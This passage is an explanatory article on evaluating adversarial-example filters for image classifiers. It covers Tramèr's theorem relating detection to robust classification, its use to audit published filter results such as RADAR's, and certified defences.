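Lapid and colleagues retrained RADAR's filters on one attack method, then tested them on that method and a closely related one from the same 2021 paper. The results therefore don't show how the filters would do against a different kind of informed attack. They also cover only 50 of ImageNet's 1,000 categories, because the retraining took so much computation.

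A more serious concern is that the attacks generally succeeded less often when Lapid and colleagues allowed larger changes to the image. An attacker allowed large changes can also make small ones, so the best possible attack must succeed at least as often with a larger allowance. The tested attacks must therefore have missed some alterations that work. With smaller allowances, up to 17% of attacks succeeded on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The published success rates at the largest allowance are close to zero, but the best possible attack there must succeed at least as often as it does with smaller allowances.

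Lapid and colleagues also write that their approach has no trade-off with accuracy on clean images, because it doesn't modify the classifier. This doesn't count the clean images that the classifier labels correctly but the filter may reject.

### Robust accuracy with rejection

Testing a filter with a few attacks can show only that those attacks failed. To know how the system would do against any attacker, an operator would need its robust accuracy with rejection. This is the share of images for which the system accepts and correctly labels the clean version, and either rejects or correctly labels every altered version within a distance ε.

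If g is the whole system, x a clean image with true label y, and d(x, x′) the distance between two images, then

robust accuracy with rejection = P(g(x) = y, and g(x′) is y or "reject" for every x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ ε)

A common distance is the largest change to any single pixel value. At ε = 8/255, an attacker may change each value by up to eight of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file. Another is the L2 distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

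This measure is stricter than the joint adversarial accuracy that many papers report. An image counts as a failure if any permitted alteration of it passes the filter and is mislabeled, or if the system rejects or mislabels the clean version. A filter that rejects everything therefore scores 0%.

For a classifier without a filter, robust accuracy is the share of images that the classifier labels correctly both in their clean form and in every altered version within ε. This seems much harder to achieve than robustness with a filter, because the classifier must correctly label every altered image, while a system with a filter can reject it.

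### Tramèr's theorem

Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that any system with a filter can be converted into a classifier that never rejects an image and whose robust accuracy at distance ε/2 is at least as high as the original system's robust accuracy with rejection at distance ε. The proof gives the construction, but the resulting classifier would be far too slow to use.

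The new classifier handles an incoming image as follows:

1. It runs the original system on the image. If the system returns a label, the classifier returns the same label.
2. If the system rejects the image, the classifier searches all images within ε/2 of it for one that the system accepts, and returns the label of that image.
3. If there is no such image, the classifier guesses.

To see why this works, take ε = 8/255 and a clean image x on which the original system is robust at that distance. Suppose an attacker changes x by at most 4/255 to make an adversarial image, a. If the system accepts a, its label must be correct, because a is within 8/255 of x.

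If the system rejects a, the search will always find an image that the system accepts, because the clean image x is accepted and lies within 4/255 of a. The search may find a different accepted image first, but that image is also within 4/255 of a, so it is at most 8/255 from x. Every accepted image within 8/255 of x gets the correct label, so the new classifier returns the correct label.

The new classifier is therefore robust at 4/255 on every image where the original system is robust at 8/255. It is also at least as accurate on clean images, because it copies every label the original system returns.

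Tramèr compares the proof to a result about codes that protect messages from transmission errors. Suppose a sender repeats each binary digit three times, so that 0 becomes 000 and 1 becomes 111. If noise flips one or two digits, the receiver can detect the error because the result is neither 000 nor 111. But choosing the closer of the two recovers the original only if a single digit flipped. The receiver can therefore detect errors twice as large as those they can correct, as in Tramèr's theorem.

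The theorem also has a converse. One can turn a classifier that is robust at ε/2 into a system that is robust with rejection at ε. The system labels an image only if the classifier gives the same label to every image within ε/2 of it, and rejects it otherwise. If an attacker changes a clean image by up to ε, the image halfway between the two is within ε/2 of both. The classifier labels this halfway image correctly because it is robust at ε/2 on the clean image. If the system accepts the attacker's image, it gives that image the same label as the halfway image, which is the correct label.

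The system built in the converse rejects every clean image that the classifier labels correctly but not robustly. This lowers its clean accuracy, which is guaranteed only to be at least as high as the classifier's robust accuracy.

### An implausible claim and its equivalent

Tramèr uses the theorem to compare claims about filters with what researchers know about classifiers. He imagines a paper that reports 90% robust accuracy with rejection on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Few readers would know whether to believe it, because research on filters has no long-standing results for comparison. But by the theorem, the result implies a classifier with 90% robust accuracy at 4/255. The best known figure for such classifiers in 2022, without extra training data, was about 79%, so a claim of 90% would have faced close scrutiny. As classifiers improve, newer claims about filters need to be compared with more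 recent figures.

Tramèr argues that the slowness of the implied classifier does not make the claim much more plausible. Training data seems to limit robust classifiers more than computing power does. On CIFAR-10, for example, adversarial training can reach 100% robust accuracy on the training images but far less on new ones. The classifier in the theorem needs no more training data than the filter, and it uses its extra computation only when it labels an image. Nobody knows how to gain robustness from that kind of computation. Tramèr accepts that it may be possible, so an implausible result is a reason to doubt a filter but does not prove that it fails.

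### An audit of 14 published filters

Tramèr applied this check to 14 published filters. Few of the papers reported robust accuracy with rejection, so he estimated a minimum from the rates they did report. Let e be the classifier's error rate on clean images, F the false rejection rate and R the recall. The system can fail on an image by mislabelling the clean version, by rejecting it or by missing an attack, so

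robust accuracy with rejection ≥ 1 − e − F − (1 − R) = R − e − F

Tramèr cites a CIFAR-10 filter by Raghuram and colleagues, with an error rate of 5%, a false rejection rate of 20% and a recall of at least 81%. These rates imply a robust accuracy with rejection of at least 56% at an L2 distance of 4.0. The true figure may be higher, because one image can fail in more than one way. By the theorem, the rates also imply a classifier with a robust accuracy of 56% at a distance of 2.0, where the best known classifier achieved 10%.

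For 12 of the 14 filters, the reported results implied a classifier more robust than the best one known. The results for a CIFAR-10 filter by Miller and colleagues implied a robust accuracy of 75% at a distance where the best classifier achieved 30%. For feature squeezing on ImageNet, the implied accuracy was 67%, compared with 54% for the best classifier.

The margin was under ten percentage points for three of the 12 filters, and for one of these the figures were only 7% and 5%. The results claimed for the other nine exceeded the best classifier's by more than ten points on at least one set of images. The results claimed for the two filters outside this group of 12 were lower than those the best classifiers achieved, so the check gives no reason to doubt these two filters, but it doesn't confirm that they work.

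Most of these papers arguably never claimed to stop every attack. They reported recall on a fixed set of attacks, which Tramèr treated as an estimate of the worst case. The audit may therefore show only that recall on fixed attacks is a poor guide to the worst case. Tramèr would largely agree, as he attributes the implausible figures mainly to the lack of tests with attackers who know about the filter. Stronger attacks have completely defeated many of the filters.

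Some papers tested attackers who knew about the filter and still reported implausible results. On handwritten digits, Raghuram and colleagues allowed such large changes that an attacker could often turn one digit into another. No filter could reliably stop an attacker who replaces a 4 with a genuine-looking 9, yet they reported catching at least 95% of attacks while wrongly rejecting 20% of clean images. The attack they tested was evidently much weaker than the best one possible.

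### Applying the check to newer filters

The same check casts doubt on RADAR's published results. In the CIFAR-10 test with ResNet-50, the classifier mislabels 6.6% of clean images, the filter rejects 5%, and fewer than 0.5% of attacks succeed at 16/255. From these figures, we calculate a robust accuracy with rejection of at least 88%. The theorem then implies that a classifier with 88% robust accuracy at 8/255 exists. The best classifier in Tramèr's comparison achieved only 79% at 4/255, half that distance.

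If attacks truly succeeded 17% of the time, the highest rate that Lapid and colleagues measured with smaller changes, the implied robust accuracy would be about 70%. Tramèr's figures for the best classifier were 79% at 4/255 and 59% at 10/255, so its accuracy at 8/255 must lie between the two, and 70% would be roughly in line with what was known in 2022. RADAR's near-perfect results therefore imply either a major advance in robust classification, which Lapid and colleagues do not claim, or attacks that were much weaker than the worst case. The attacks succeeded less often with larger changes, which suggests that they were weak.

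AEGIS's results are too incomplete for this check. Boughdiri and colleagues do not state how large the FGSM and PGD changes were, how accurately the classifier labels objects, or what share of each attack's images the discriminator catches.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem does not give a practical way to turn a good filter into a good classifier, because the search in its second step is too large. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, and a change of up to four steps in either direction gives nine possibilities for each. The search would therefore cover 9³⁰⁷² images, a number with more than 2,900 digits (our calculation). Clever search methods could skip most of them but might miss the few that the system accepts. Tramèr thinks an efficient version of the theorem is unlikely, at least with this approach.

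The theorem therefore does not rule out filters that are useful in practice. A system that is robust with rejection at 8/255 may run quickly, but the only known way to get equally robust labels from it at 4/255 would be far too slow to use. Rejection can also double the distance at which a system is robust, which helps an operator who can do without some labels.

The proof also depends on the triangle inequality, a property of distances. If one image is within 4/255 of a second, and the second is within 4/255 of a third, then the first and third are within 8/255 of each other. Patch attacks break this rule if their size is measured as the area of one connected patch. Suppose one small patch covers the top left corner of a picture and another covers the bottom right. A single patch large enough to make both changes would cover most of the picture. The theorem therefore does not cover patches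 measured this way, and Tramèr leaves open whether a similar result holds for them.

### Certified filters

Certified defences avoid the problem of weak tests because they come with a mathematical proof that no alteration within a given distance can succeed on a particular image. Tramèr compared the best certified classifier he knew of on CIFAR-10 with a recent certified system that can reject images. The theorem and its converse suggest that the system that can reject images should do about as well at twice a given distance as the classifier does at that distance.

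| Classifier without rejection | System with rejection |
|---|---|
| 39% at 4/255 | 37% at 8/255 |
| 33% at 8/255 | 32% at 16/255 |

The figures in each row differ by at most two percentage points, which supports the view that rejection roughly doubles the distance and does little more. Tramèr considers this evidence weaker than it looks. With unlimited computation, one could certify any classifier by checking every image within the distance, so slow certified classifiers could plausibly be much better than the known ones.

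Certified figures are also far lower than those from tests with particular attacks. For one of the 12 filters with implausible results, the implied robust accuracy with rejection was at least 96% on CIFAR-10 at 4/255, while the certified system achieved 37% at 8/255. But the 37% holds against any attacker who stays within that distance, including one who knows exactly how the filter works.
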